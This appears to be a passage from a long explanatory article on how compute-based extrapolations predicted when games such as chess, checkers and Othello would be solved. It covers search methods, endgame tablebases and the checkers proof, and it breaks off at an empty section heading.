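# How well forecasts based on computing power predicted when games and search problems would be solved

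## How computing power is turned into a predicted date

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when computers would reach milestones in games and search problems, such as beating the world chess champion, proving the result of perfect play in checkers, or factoring a number of a given length. Many of these forecasts are compute extrapolations. The forecaster estimates how much computation the task needs, how much a computer can do today, and how fast that amount is growing, then calculates the year in which a computer will be able to do enough. People now apply the same method to artificial intelligence in general, where they often disagree about what the task is and whether a machine has done it. Forecasts about games are easier to check because the rules stay the same, researchers can often count or estimate the possible positions, and most of the milestones have a date.

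### Positions, trees and solutions

The games covered here have two players, no dice and no hidden cards. Each legal move from the starting position leads to a new position with its own legal moves, and so on until the game ends. This branching structure is called the game tree. One move by one player is called a ply rather than a move because chess players often count a turn by each side as a single move.

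A game's state-space size is the number of positions that legal play can reach. Its game-tree size is the number of end points in a tree deep enough to settle the result. The game-tree size can be much larger, because players can reach the same position by many different orders of moves. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 5,478 legal positions but roughly 9! = 362,880 end points. For bigger games, both numbers are estimates. Allis put Othello's game-tree size at 10^58 by assuming 10 choices a turn over 58 plies. To estimate its state-space size, Allis took the number of conceivable disc arrangements, tested a random sample for legality and scaled the total down to about 10^28.

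*Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2018) lists estimates of both sizes for eighteen games. The selection below adds the year each game was solved, taken from Allis and from *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023).

| Game | State-space size | Game-tree size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic (4 × 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe) | 10^30 | 10^34 | 1980 |
| Connect Four | 10^14 | 10^21 | 1988 |
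| Go-moku (five in a row) | 10^105 | 10^70 | 1992 |
| Nine men's morris | 10^10 | 10^50 | 1993 |
| Awari | 10^12 | 10^32 | 2002 |
| Checkers | 10^21 | 10^31 | 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 10^58 | 2023 |
| Chess | 10^46 | 10^123 | no |
| Go | 10^172 | 10^360 | no |

Games were not solved in order of size. Awari is smaller than Qubic on both measures but was solved 22 years later. Heule and Rothkrantz, in *Solving games*, argue from cases like this that solvability depends mostly on whether some available method can shrink the proof. The first solution of Qubic stored 2,929 positions, while the solution of awari covered 889 billion. The work needed to solve a game therefore depends on both the game and the method, which makes it hard to express as a single number.

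Solving a game also differs from playing it better than people. An Othello program won a game against the reigning world champion in 1980, but researchers only found the result of perfect play 43 years later. The main reason, according to Müller, is that a strong player can concentrate on a few plausible moves for both sides, while a solver has to answer every move open to the losing side, including obviously bad ones.

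Allis distinguished three levels of solution, and researchers still use them.

- A game is **ultra-weakly solved** when we know the result of perfect play from the starting position, though perhaps not how to achieve it. Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, is the standard case. It cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy the first player could borrow it. The first player must therefore have a win, but the argument does not reveal the moves.
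- A game is **weakly solved** when we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position.
- A game is **strongly solved** when we have such a strategy for every legal position, including those that only arise after a blunder.

Allis added that the strategy must run on reasonable resources, meaning something like a modern computer and a few minutes a move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because a known procedure would find the answer if left running for long enough. Not all papers follow Allis's definitions. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) repeats the three definitions without the resource condition, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) uses "weakly solved" for games where only the value of the starting position is known, which is Allis's ultra-weak level.

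### The search methods and the rating scale

Retrograde analysis works backwards from finished positions. The program first lists every position whose result follows directly from the rules, such as checkmate. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this pass until nothing new is marked, and the remaining positions are usually draws. This produces an endgame tablebase, a stored table of perfect results that strongly solves the positions it covers. The method suits games like chess and checkers, where captures leave small, self-contained endings, but it works poorly for Othello, where the board fills up. It needs storage as well as speed. Heule and Rothkrantz note that a program can pack five win-draw-loss results into one byte, but a table of 10^18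 positions would still take about 200,000 terabytes.

Alpha-beta search works forwards. Suppose White has found that move A guarantees a draw, and now looks at move B. If the program finds one Black reply to B that wins for Black, it can drop B at once, because the other replies cannot make B any better for White. With b moves in each position and a depth of d plies, a naive search visits b^d end points. A search that always tries the best move first needs only about b^(d/2), so the same computer can look up to twice as far ahead. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the exact number as b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the first d/2 is rounded up and the second is rounded down. With 40 moves in each position and a depth of four plies, this reduces 2,560,000 end points to 3,199.

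How close real programs come to this ideal matters for forecasts, because programs already near it can save little more work by ordering moves better. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested strong programs for chess, Othello and checkers. At positions that the programs had searched deeply, the first move tried was good enough to end the search there more than 90% of the time, and the total work was within a small factor of the usual theoretical minimum. But they also found that the real minimum is lower, because a program can save work by choosing refutations that lead to smaller trees and by steering into positions it has already examined. They concluded that the formula with constant b and d is a poor predictor of the work a real game needs.

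The Elo rating measures playing strength from results against other rated players, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. If one player's rating is higher by Δ points, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score 76%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Forecasters usually convert computing power into search depth, and then search depth into a rating. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from each turn, so even an ideal alpha-beta search does about six times as much work for each extra ply. Each extra ply therefore requires 2.6 doublings of computing power, which take nearly four years if power doubles every 18 months. Forecasters then need the number of rating points gained per ply, which chess programmers estimated from matches.

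### The formula

Let C0 be the amount of work that a given budget can buy at the date t0, in a run of some agreed length. Let D be the doubling time of computing power. At a later date t the same budget buys C0 × 2^((t − t0)/D). If W is the work the task needs, the task becomes affordable when the two are equal, and solving for the date gives

T = t0 + D × log2(W / C0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still missing. A better algorithm lowers W, and a larger budget raises C0.

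The growth rule comes from Moore's law, originally an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues used it, half in jest, to work out whether a scientist should buy a computer now or wait. They assumed that the computing power available at a fixed price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine should start today. A longer one will finish sooner if the scientist waits until a new machine can do it in 26 months.

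A program that examines 10^6 positions a second would need about 31,700 years to search a game with 10^18 positions. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) uses the same two numbers but gives a running time of 100,000 years, which is a mistake in the division. For the search to take one year, computing power has to grow 31,700-fold, which is about 15 doublings. If each doubling takes 18 months, the year-long run can begin in about 22 years. The one-year limit is arbitrary but has little effect on the predicted date. By the rule of Gottbrath and colleagues, the search finishes earliest if it starts after 21 years. It would then end just before year 23, about six months sooner than the one-year run.

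Because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the estimated computing time, a large error in the estimate changes the date only a little. Mistakenly using 100,000 years instead of 31,700, a factor of three, moves the date by two and a half years.

### Five ways to be wrong

A **size error** is a misjudgement of how much work the task needs with the forecaster's intended method. If the game turns out to have 10^19 positions instead of 10^18, the date becomes five years later. Tenfold mistakes are easy to make because even a rough count of the valid positions is hard to get for many games. For chess, Schaeffer and Lake gave 10^44 positions and Hsu gave 10^46. A hundredfold difference like this would change the predicted date for enumerating them all by ten years.

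A **hardware error** is a mistake about how fast speed, memory or storage per unit of money will grow. If the doubling time is 24 months instead of 18, the wait in the example rises from 22 years to 30. The added delay grows with the number of doublings required, so hardware errors affect long forecasts most, whereas a tenfold size error adds five years however distant the date. Hardware errors are also likely. *Simulations* (2012) points out that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (2019) puts the doubling time at almost two years from 1965 to 2013, with slower growth since, and *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) predicts that growth will continue at a gradually falling rate.

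An **algorithm error** occurs when methods turn out better or worse than the forecast assumed, and it can be much larger than the other errors. The example assumed that the program must visit all 10^18 positions, but proving a result from the starting position may require far fewer. Schaeffer and Lake explain that where one side can win, the proof needs only one good move for that side, together with every reply by the other. These positions form the proof tree, which in the best case contains about the square root of the total number of positions. In the example, that is 10^9 positions, which would take 17 minutes to compute without the 22-year wait.

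A forecast cannot rely on the best case, because the program cannot identify in advance which 10^9 positions it needs. Allis wrote in 1994 that solving Othello in the coming decades would require some structure in the game that nobody had yet found. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a solution by a refined alpha-beta search on a large computer cluster, which examined far fewer positions than earlier work had predicted. By Müller's figures, the search covered about 10^18 of the game's 10^28 positions, still ten thousand times the square-root best case of 10^14. The same shortfall in the worked example would leave 10^13 positions to search, about four months of computing, so the wait would still disappear.

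Improvements in method also help with strong solutions, which must cover every position. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) built a complete table of results for Connect Four in 47 hours on one processor core, after researchers had believed such a table infeasible. The program processes whole sets of positions at once in a compressed form. In 2014 another team had estimated that a related approach would take 93 days on a machine with more memory. Newer hardware probably explains some of that difference, but when Böck tried the older way of encoding the board on the same machine, the computation did not fit in 128 gigabytes of memory, as it did with a more compact encoding.

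An **effort error** is a misjudgement of how much money, machine time and labour people will spend. In the example, using ten machines instead of one brings the date forward by five years, and using a thousand brings it forward by fifteen. A forecast can also be too early, because the formula gives the year in which a task becomes affordable, and people may not choose to do it then. Allis calculated in 1994 that two terabytes of disk would be enough to solve awari, but expected a delay of several years simply because the project was not a high priority for anyone. A team solved the game in 2002 on a parallel machine with 144 processors.

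The last kind, **target error**, arises when a milestone is defined so loosely that people can dispute its date. It is unrelated to computing power. In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher, won one game against a self-described master, and press reports led many people to believe that checkers was solved. Schaeffer and Lake call this solving a game "publicly". They distinguish it from solving a game practically (building a program better than every human) and provably (proving the result of perfect play). Checkers was solved publicly in 1962, practically in 1994 and provably in 2007, so a forecaster who had written only "checkers will be solved" could choose among dates spanning 45 years.

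### Errors that cancel

Several of these errors can act on one forecast in opposite directions, so a correct date is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it. Suppose the forecaster in the example predicts a date 22 years ahead, assuming one machine and an 18-month doubling time. Computing power in fact doubles every 24 months, which alone would make the forecast more than seven years too early. But the team that takes up the problem has thirteen machines, which offsets the slower doubling, and it starts its year-long run almost exactly on the predicted date. If the forecaster then applies the same assumptions to a game with a thousand times as many positions, the forecast is 37 years, while the actual wait with thirteen machines and a 24-month doubling time is 42 years.

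Separating a forecast's error about hardware from its error about methods requires more than the predicted and actual dates. It also requires a record of the method, the machine and the running time, and even then the split is rough. *Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory*, which concerns a different kind of search problem, gives a simple version of the calculation. Its slowest model was 30 to 333 times faster than the best solving times of 2010, depending on the dataset. Allowing a factor of 16 for eight years of better hardware leaves a factor of between 2 and 21 for the method. That remainder also includes any hardware difference the factor of 16 misses, such as a machine with more processors than was usual for its year.

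## Chess endgame tablebases: forecasts where the positions can be counted

Endgame tablebases come closest to a controlled test of forecasts based on computing power. A complete table needs a result for every position, so no search method can skip most of them, as one did for Othello. Forecasters can also count the positions before the table is built, which removes almost all the error in estimating the problem's size. They must still estimate how well the results compress, how much memory the computation needs, how fast hardware will improve and whether anyone will fund the work.

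### Positions and bits

Kirill Kryukov calculated the exact number of legal positions for each number of pieces, counting kings and pawns as pieces and mirror images as one position. *When will 8 piece tablebase be ready?*, a forum discussion started by Chessqueen (2021), lists the totals. Dividing each total by the one before it gives the growth factors.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Growth over one piece fewer |
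|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 340 |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 146 |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 112 |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 90 |

The factor shrinks because each new piece has fewer free squares and more often duplicates a piece already on the board. These counts include positions where castling is still possible, which most tablebases ignore, but those make up less than 0.2% of the 8-piece total, according to *Op1*, an article from the free chess server Lichess.

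Storage is harder to predict because it depends on what the table records. If a table records only that a position is won, a program using it can shuffle its pieces forever without winning, so most tables also record a distance. Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate, distance to conversion is the number to a winning capture or promotion, and distance to zeroing is the number to a winning capture or any winning pawn move. Captures and pawn moves reset the count for the 50-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without either.

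Dividing each set's size by its number of positions shows how much the choice matters. The Nalimov sizes come from Regan's *Can We Solve Chess One Day?* (2010), the Lomonosov size from Chessdom, and the Syzygy size from revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

| Tablebase | Pieces | Information recorded | Size | Bits per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nalimov | up to 5 | distance to mate | 7.05 GB | 2.2 |
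| Nalimov | 6 | distance to mate | 1.2 TB | 2.5 |
| Lomonosov | 7 | distance to mate | 140 TB | 2.6 |
| Syzygy | 7 | result and distance to zeroing | 18.4 TB | 0.35 |
| Op1 | part of 8 | distance to conversion | 69 TB | 1.1 |

For the same seven pieces, the Syzygy files are less than a seventh the size of the Lomonosov files. That difference equals nearly three doublings of storage, or more than four years of growth if storage doubles every 18 months. If the Lomonosov set is 100 TB, as revoof put it, the difference would be a little over two doublings. The main reason is that a distance takes at least a byte per position before compression and compresses badly, whereas a win, draw or loss is often the same for long runs of neighbouring positions (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004, *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*).

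The size of a table's files also depends on how balanced the ending is. Ronald de Man, who designed the Syzygy format and posts as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, built a table for six knights and a king against a lone king. White nearly always wins, so the results file takes only 46 MB, but almost every position needs a distance, and the distance file takes 1.64 GB. With four knights against two rooks, the results file takes 19 GB, but most positions are draws and need no distance, so the distance file takes under 5 GB.

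These differences average out across whole sets. The Syzygy format uses 0.30 bits per position for up to five pieces, 0.34 for six and 0.35 for seven. In 2021 a contributor to Chessqueen's discussion assumed 0.4 bits per position for eight pieces and estimated a total of 1.7 pebibytes (1.9 PB). Five years later de Man estimated that the complete eight-piece set would take 1.5 to 2 PB. At the Lomonosov density it would take about 12.6 PB.

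### Forecasts up to seven pieces

In 1965 Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, published a method and a date for chess endings. Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reprinted the paper. Bellman gave each position p with White to move a value f(p) of 1 if White wins, −1 if White loses and 0 for a draw, and wrote

f(p) = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of f(next position))

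No computer could store f for all of chess. Bellman got around this by separating moves that a player can undo from moves that are permanent. In an ending with only kings and pawns, a king can step back, but pawn moves and captures are permanent. Positions with the same arrangement of pawns form a group with at most 64² = 4,096 placements of the two kings, few enough to fit in the fast memory of a 1965 computer. The program first solves the groups nearest the end of the game, then uses those results to solve the groups that lead into them.

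Bellman thought that existing computers could settle most king-and-pawn endings this way, and that computers available "within ten years or so" could handle endings with kings, pieces and pawns. It is hard to say whether this came true, because Bellman did not say how many pieces he meant. Ströhlein's tables date from 1970, though ChessBase credits a later author with the first tablebase. In 1978 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had a table for queen against rook, which the US champion Walter Browne tried to beat. If Bellman meant endings with one piece a side and any number of pawns, the closest match is FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero wrote in 2012. Lichess notes that it works only when each side has exactly one piece besides king and pawns, and that it has to calculate each position from scratch. On that reading the forecast was 37 years too early. If Bellman meant all endings with kings,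 pieces and pawns, nobody has solved them yet.

This is mostly a target error, but the size estimate was also incomplete, because Bellman estimated the storage for one group but not the number of groups. Adding one piece per side raises the number of placements from 4,096 to 64⁴, or 16.8 million. The number of groups also grows, since eight pawns with up to six squares each can form as many as 1.7 million structures before any captures.

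In 2003, Schaeffer and colleagues thought the complete 6-piece chess tables "unlikely to be completed in the near future", but Eugene Nalimov's set was ready around 2005. Hardware can't explain the mistake, because Schaeffer and colleagues had just finished tables for 13 trillion checkers positions, more than three times the number in the 6-piece chess set. They had argued that few developers had the expertise, motivation, patience and machines for such a project, so this forecast, unlike the previous one, failed because it misjudged effort. The job has since become routine, and a copy of the Syzygy generator that thebigfuzzy published as *tb* builds every 6-piece table on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

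In May 2010, Regan reported an estimate of about 70 TB for the seven-piece tables and said that the computation might finish by 2015. Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov built the tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University, and the Chess Programming Wiki dates the last of them to August 2012. The tables took twice the estimated space but were finished three years sooner. The low storage estimate should have made the forecast too early, but access to a supercomputer more than made up for it.

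Even here, a forecast of "seven-piece tablebases" could be judged against 2006, 2012 or 2018. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) traces the history through the longest forced wins. Lewis Stiller found a 262-move win with six pieces in a 1991 thesis, 14 years before the complete six-piece set. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced a 517-move win with seven pieces in 2006, and the Lomonosov tables followed in 2012. The Lomonosov team skipped endings where six pieces face a lone king, so the first complete seven-piece set is the Syzygy one of August 2018. Bojun Guo generated it in five months on two machines, one of them with 384 processor threads and more than 1 TB of memory.

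### From seven pieces to eight

The step from seven to eight pieces multiplies the number of positions by 90. If the work and storage grow in proportion, the step requires log2(90) = 6.5 doublings. Those take 9.7 years if computing power doubles every 18 months and 13 years if it doubles every 24 months.

The same calculation can be checked against the previous step, from six pieces to seven. That step takes 6.8 doublings, or 10.2 years with an 18-month doubling time and 13.6 years with a two-year one. The actual gap between the two complete distance-to-mate sets, Nalimov and Lomonosov, was about seven years. With an 18-month doubling time, a computing budget a little over four times larger would account for the difference, and moving the job to a supercomputer easily provides that increase.

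Calculating from the Lomonosov set gives 2022 or 2025 for the complete 8-piece set, but both dates have passed without it. Calculating from the Syzygy set, which took far less hardware, gives 2028 or 2031.

Other forecasts for eight pieces estimated the hardware needed. A contributor to the thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (Halbersma, 2024) quotes one from about 2014 that put the requirement at 10 PB of disk and 50 TB of memory, which only the ten largest supercomputers could then supply. In 2021 a contributor to Chessqueen's discussion still estimated 50 to 100 TB of memory and 10 to 20 PB of disk, plus a couple of million for electricity.

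Early estimates of the memory needed for 8-piece tables were far too high. Nordlandia (2026) asked in *Tablebase suggestion* whether such tables would be feasible around 2030. De Man answered in February that the largest tables without pawns would need 37.2 TB of memory at one byte per position, then noticed that an existing algorithm would cut this to 2.32 TB by using one bit per position and covering only one side to move. By May, de Man had written a generator that needs 128 GB.

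The program sorts positions by the squares of the two kings. Without pawns there are 462 distinct ways to place the kings, and each defines a slice containing every arrangement of the other six pieces. A king moves only one square at a time, so a move leads either to the same slice or to a neighbouring one. De Man (2026) explained in *Tablebase suggestion* that the program never needs more than 19 slices in memory at once, and the rest can stay on disk. For the largest endings, 19 slices take 97.9 GB.

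Going from 50 TB to 128 GB is a 390-fold reduction, equal to about 13 years of hardware growth at an 18-month doubling time and larger than the step from seven pieces to eight. Urban Koistinen described nearly the same scheme on a forum in 2010, before either of the forecasts that put the requirement at 50 TB.

The scheme saves memory but reads and writes a great deal of data. In February de Man expected this to wear out solid-state drives. Compressing the temporary files solved most of that problem. For five knights against a queen, it cut the data written from about 12,600 GB to 526 GB.

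Running time is now the larger obstacle for anyone working alone. The complete set has 2,520 tables, one for each combination of pieces. De Man expected the largest pawnless tables to take about 12.5 days each on a good desktop computer, and the largest tables with one pawn about a month. At a month each, the 792 tables with one pawn would alone take 66 years. More computers would shorten this, because de Man's program can build all the pawnless tables in parallel, then all those with one pawn, and so on. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, Koistinen's (2026) exchange with de Man, another contributor estimated very roughly that 100 machines could finish in a year at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

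The extrapolation from 2012 was probably about right on when a complete set of 8-piece tables would become affordable, but nobody has paid for one. This may be partly because chess programs would gain so little. H. G. Muller, an experienced chess programmer, argued in 2021 that 8-piece tables would add nothing to a good program's Elo rating, because during a game the program could work out the few endings that matter.

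In February 2026 de Man guessed that someone would eventually generate all the 8-piece tables, but was less sure about the 9-piece tables. In May de Man did not expect the complete 8-piece set before the end of 2030, and wrote that it might never happen. After the first two test tables, the work looked "quite doable", apart from storing and distributing 2 PB of files. The files would fill about 83 disks of 24 TB, and Koistinen offered to host them. The end of 2030 fits the extrapolation from the 2018 Syzygy set. That may be a coincidence, because so much now depends on one or two volunteers.

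### What exists of the 8-piece set

As of June 2026, no complete 8-piece set existed. The largest public part is op1, which Bourzutschky generated and Lichess put online in February 2026. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote without a capture first. It leaves out endings where one side has only a king and a pawn.

The restriction helps in two ways. First, it reduces the number of pawn placements. Two pawns can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, but only 120 of these, about 5%, are opposing pairs. Second, and more importantly, op1 needs far fewer other tables. When a pawn promotes, the position becomes a different 8-piece ending, which the program must already have solved. For king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and one pawn, there are 175 such endings. In op1, a move without a capture always leads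 to another op1 position, because the two pawns remain opposed, and a capture leads to a known 7-piece position. The program can therefore start with endings that have a single opposing pair and no other pawns, then add pawns one at a time. This method applies the distinction between permanent and reversible moves that Bellman drew 60 years earlier.

Op1 has about 5.0 × 10^14 positions, slightly more than the complete 7-piece set but only 1.3% of all 8-piece positions. Yet it includes about half of the 8-piece endings that occur in real games, because a game starts with eight pairs of opposing pawns and at least one pair often survives. Op1 therefore gives players about half the benefit of the full 8-piece tables, which may weaken the case for computing the rest. Lichess says that full 8-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

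Bourzutschky has also generated many pawnless 8-piece endings, but has published mainly statistics because the files are so large. De Man has begun to check these results. For five knights against a queen, Bourzutschky counted 459 more wins with White to move than de Man did, out of 99.65 billion. Either at least one of the counts is wrong, or Bourzutschky and de Man treated some positions differently.

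These results also tested a forecast about the longest forced wins in the tables. Researchers had noticed that the longest win roughly doubles with each extra piece, a pattern known as Haworth's Law. On that basis, a forecast from about 2014 raised the hope of finding a mate in more than 1,000 moves with eight pieces, though probably not before 2020. Rocky64, in *Eight-piece tablebases*, quotes Bourzutschky's first results, in which the longest pawnless win took 400 moves to a capture or mate. By May 2022 the record was 584 moves, in an ending with one pair of blocked pawns. Bourzutschky's explanation is that a crowded board offers more captures, which cut long wins short. De Man said the doubling rule was "based on nothing". The rule rested on only a few data points and had no mechanism behind it, unlike the growth in the number of positions, which follows from the rules of chess.

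### Extending the calculation to all of chess

The forum thread *How long it will take a Super Computer to solve chess?* reproduces a passage from Wikipedia with a forecast for the full game: if computing power keeps growing exponentially, chess would be solved "before 2250". The formula gives similar dates. Going from the 4.2 × 10^14 positions of the 7-piece set to the 10^44 that Schaeffer and Lake gave for chess takes 98 doublings, and going to Hsu's 10^46 takes 104. Counting from the Lomonosov tables of 2012:

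| Legal positions in chess | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^44 | 2159 | 2208 |
| 10^46 | 2169 | 2221 |

The choice of estimate matters much less than whether doubling can continue for about 150 years or more, and physical limits make that very unlikely.

At 0.35 bits per position, a table of 10^44 positions holds 3.5 × 10^43 bits. Stored at one silicon atom per bit, the table would be a solid ball about 110 km across, or about 510 km for 10^46 positions. A 24 TB disk weighing 700 grams has roughly 80 billion atoms per bit, so storage density could double about 36 more times before reaching one atom per bit. The other 60 or so doublings would have to come from building more storage. Energy is also a limit, because erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Erasing one bit for each of 10^44 positions would take as much energy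 as the world now uses in about 500 years, and retrograde analysis goes over its positions many times.

These limits apply to a strong solution of chess, while a weak one could be much smaller. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on checkers, said that even attempting to solve chess would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing. He added that solving checkers had taught him never to underestimate advances in technology. By 2015 he was more definite, telling a reporter that chess would not be solved in his lifetime (excerpted by Hot Air as *Will computers solve chess?*, 2015). Larger tablebases are unlikely to change this soon, as de Man sees no chance that even complete 8-piece tables would help solve the game.

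The forecast for chess depends heavily on the method. The Othello computation of 2023 covered 10^18 positions, ten thousand times its square-root best case. If a proof for chess exceeded its own best case by the same factor, it would cover 10^26 to 10^27 positions, which is 27 to 30 doublings more. At 18 months per doubling, the proof would come in the 2060s, about a century before the earliest date for a full table. There is little reason to trust this date, because nobody has shown that the same factor would hold for chess. An Othello game ends within about 60 plies, while a chess win can take more than 500 moves before the first capture, and a search that stops earlier may not be able to tell such a win from a draw.

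## Checkers: forecasts that depended on the size of a proof

A proof that checkers is a draw needs only some of the positions in a complete tablebase, and nobody knows how many until the proof is nearly finished. Forecasts therefore depended on guesses about the size of the proof, and the figures published between 1965 and 2007 ranged from 10^9 to 5 × 10^20.

### Bellman's assumption about kings

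In checkers, each side starts with 12 pieces called men, which move only forwards. A man that reaches the far edge becomes a king, which can also move backwards. A player who can capture must do so.

In the 1965 paper on chess endings, as reprinted by Haworth, Bellman also thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. As in chess, he planned to group positions by their permanent features, in this case the number of men left. Kings make this harder because they can move back and forth, so Bellman assumed that a program could recognise a win, loss or draw as soon as there were five or more kings on the board. He admitted that this was false for composed problems, but thought it held in actual play and expected bigger computers to make the assumption unnecessary.

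Later endgame tables showed how much the assumption left out. In one ending with eight kings, where five kings face three kings and two men, the longest forced win takes 279 ply.

Even with the assumption, the problem was far too big. Bellman did not estimate the number of positions, but the counting formula that Schaeffer and Lake published in 1996 gives more than 10^17 positions with four kings or fewer. That is over 2,500 times as many as in the largest tables used to solve the game, which were finished in 2005. Bellman's forecast was about 32 years too early, mostly because he misjudged the size of the problem. Schaeffer and Lake blame the publicity around Samuel's program for the prediction. Bellman mentioned the program, but his argument rested on dynamic programming and would have been just as wrong if he had left the program out.

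### Chinook and the "near future"

In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on a checkers program, Chinook, and started building endgame tablebases. Schaeffer (2007) called the attempt to solve the game naïve, given the number of positions and the computers of the time.

The project's first goal was to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley won the 1992 match against Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws, and Chinook took the title. Tinsley died the following year, so nobody could settle which of the two was better. Schaeffer's 2007 slides, *One Jump Ahead*, give this as a reason for solving the game, since only a proof could show that the machine was better. That motive, which no trend in computing power would have predicted,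 helped keep the project going for 18 years.

One of Chinook's losses shows why a proof began to look possible. In a 1990 game against Tinsley, Chinook made a mistake on its tenth move, with 18 pieces still on the board. Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that", and Chinook resigned on move 36. By 1996 the team had extended the tables from six pieces to eight, and the program could prove that the tenth move lost and that another move would have drawn. It solved the last position of the game first, saved the result, and stepped back one move at a time, so each new search could stop when it reached a position it had already solved.

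Schaeffer and Lake wrote in 1996 that a proof was in "the near future" and that current technology was good enough to weakly solve the game. They started from the 5 × 10^20 ways of arranging up to 24 pieces. They then removed positions where one side was at least three pieces ahead and those with 12 or more pieces and an implausible number of kings, which left slightly less than 10^18. They took the square root of that number to get their best case for the size of the proof, 10^9 positions.

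The square-root rule applies to a game that one side can win. Strong players expected checkers to be a draw, and showing that a game is a draw takes two proofs, one that Black can avoid losing and one that White can. Needing both only doubles the total proof size in the best case.

There were already signs that the work would be slow. The nine-piece tables needed more computing and storage than the team had, and the team expected to finish only a small percentage of them in 1995. They had also only just begun a systematic search of one opening, and wrote that a single success would validate the approach. Their first success came in January 2005, and the complete proof in April 2007, 11 years after the forecast. Since "near future" has no date, it's hard to say how wrong they were, but the technology of the time was clearly not enough.

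### The pause from 1997 to 2001

The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* lists the first attempt as unsuccessful and says the team put the project on hold in 1997. The team later explained the problem had still been too hard. Schaeffer was also waiting for 64-bit processors to mature. *Computers Solve Checkers*, the report in Scientific American, describes dozens of computers working "night and day for 18 years", but the project was on hold for about four of those years.

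The team waited for 64-bit machines because a 32-bit number can label only about 4.3 billion positions. They had divided the eight-piece tables into slices that fit this limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2003 that the largest ten-piece slice had 104 billion positions, which takes 37 bits. The team could have cut the slices more finely, as two other programmers had done, but the limit still made the larger tables awkward to build. A smooth curve of growing computing power would not show this obstacle.

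When the team restarted in 2001, they could compute the eight-piece tables in a month. By their account, the original computation had taken seven years, from 1989 to 1996. They used updated versions of the same algorithms, so most of the speedup probably came from better machines.

Sources differ on when the team first finished the eight-piece tables:

- The 2003 paper gives 1993.
- *Project Milestones* gives 1994.
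- The University of Alberta's *Historical News* has a notice dated 12 July 1995 announcing that the tables now included all eight-piece positions.
- The team's 2007 account gives 1996.

The 1995 notice is the best evidence for the date of the complete set because it is the only one of these sources written at the time. The earlier dates may refer to part of the set, since Chinook used only a subset in the 1994 match.

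The estimate of hardware growth depends on when the original tables were finished. Going from seven years to one month is an 84-fold speedup, or a doubling every 18 months from the middle of the original computation to the end of 2001. If the tables were finished in 1993, the speedup is 48-fold and the doubling time is 23 months. Both doubling times are close to the usual figures for Moore's law, but this is only a rough check, because the number of machines varied and the early years included a lot of programming.

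Processors had sped up more than disks, so some parts of the program that had been limited by processor speed were now limited by disk speed. Other parts that had been limited by the disk were now limited by the processor, because the new machines had enough memory to avoid many disk reads.

### The 2003 estimate

By June 2003 the team had finished the nine-piece tables and the part of the ten-piece tables with five pieces on each side. This took 18 months and roughly 15 years of processor time on a 1.5 GHz machine.

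A new compression method reduced the ten-piece part from an expected 400 GB to 125 GB. The program did not store results for positions where either side could capture, because it could recover them by playing on and looking up the positions that followed. For the rest, it stored the lengths of runs of identical results, along with a marker wherever a simple rule failed to predict the next result. The rule was right about 95% of the time. If storage capacity doubles every 18 months, the reduction was equivalent to two and a half years of growth.

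The same paper estimated that far fewer positions, about 1.46 × 10^14, were relevant to a proof. The estimate assumed that neither side would be more than one piece ahead, that neither side would have over two more kings than the other, and that there would be few kings while many pieces remained. The paper's totals imply no kings with 15 or more pieces on the board.

The tables already covered about 5% of these positions, but Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that it was too early to tell how soon they would solve the game. I think their caution was justified.

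The estimate did not cover how often a search would return to the same position, and the paper noted that a proof might also need some of the lopsided positions that had been excluded.

### How the proof worked

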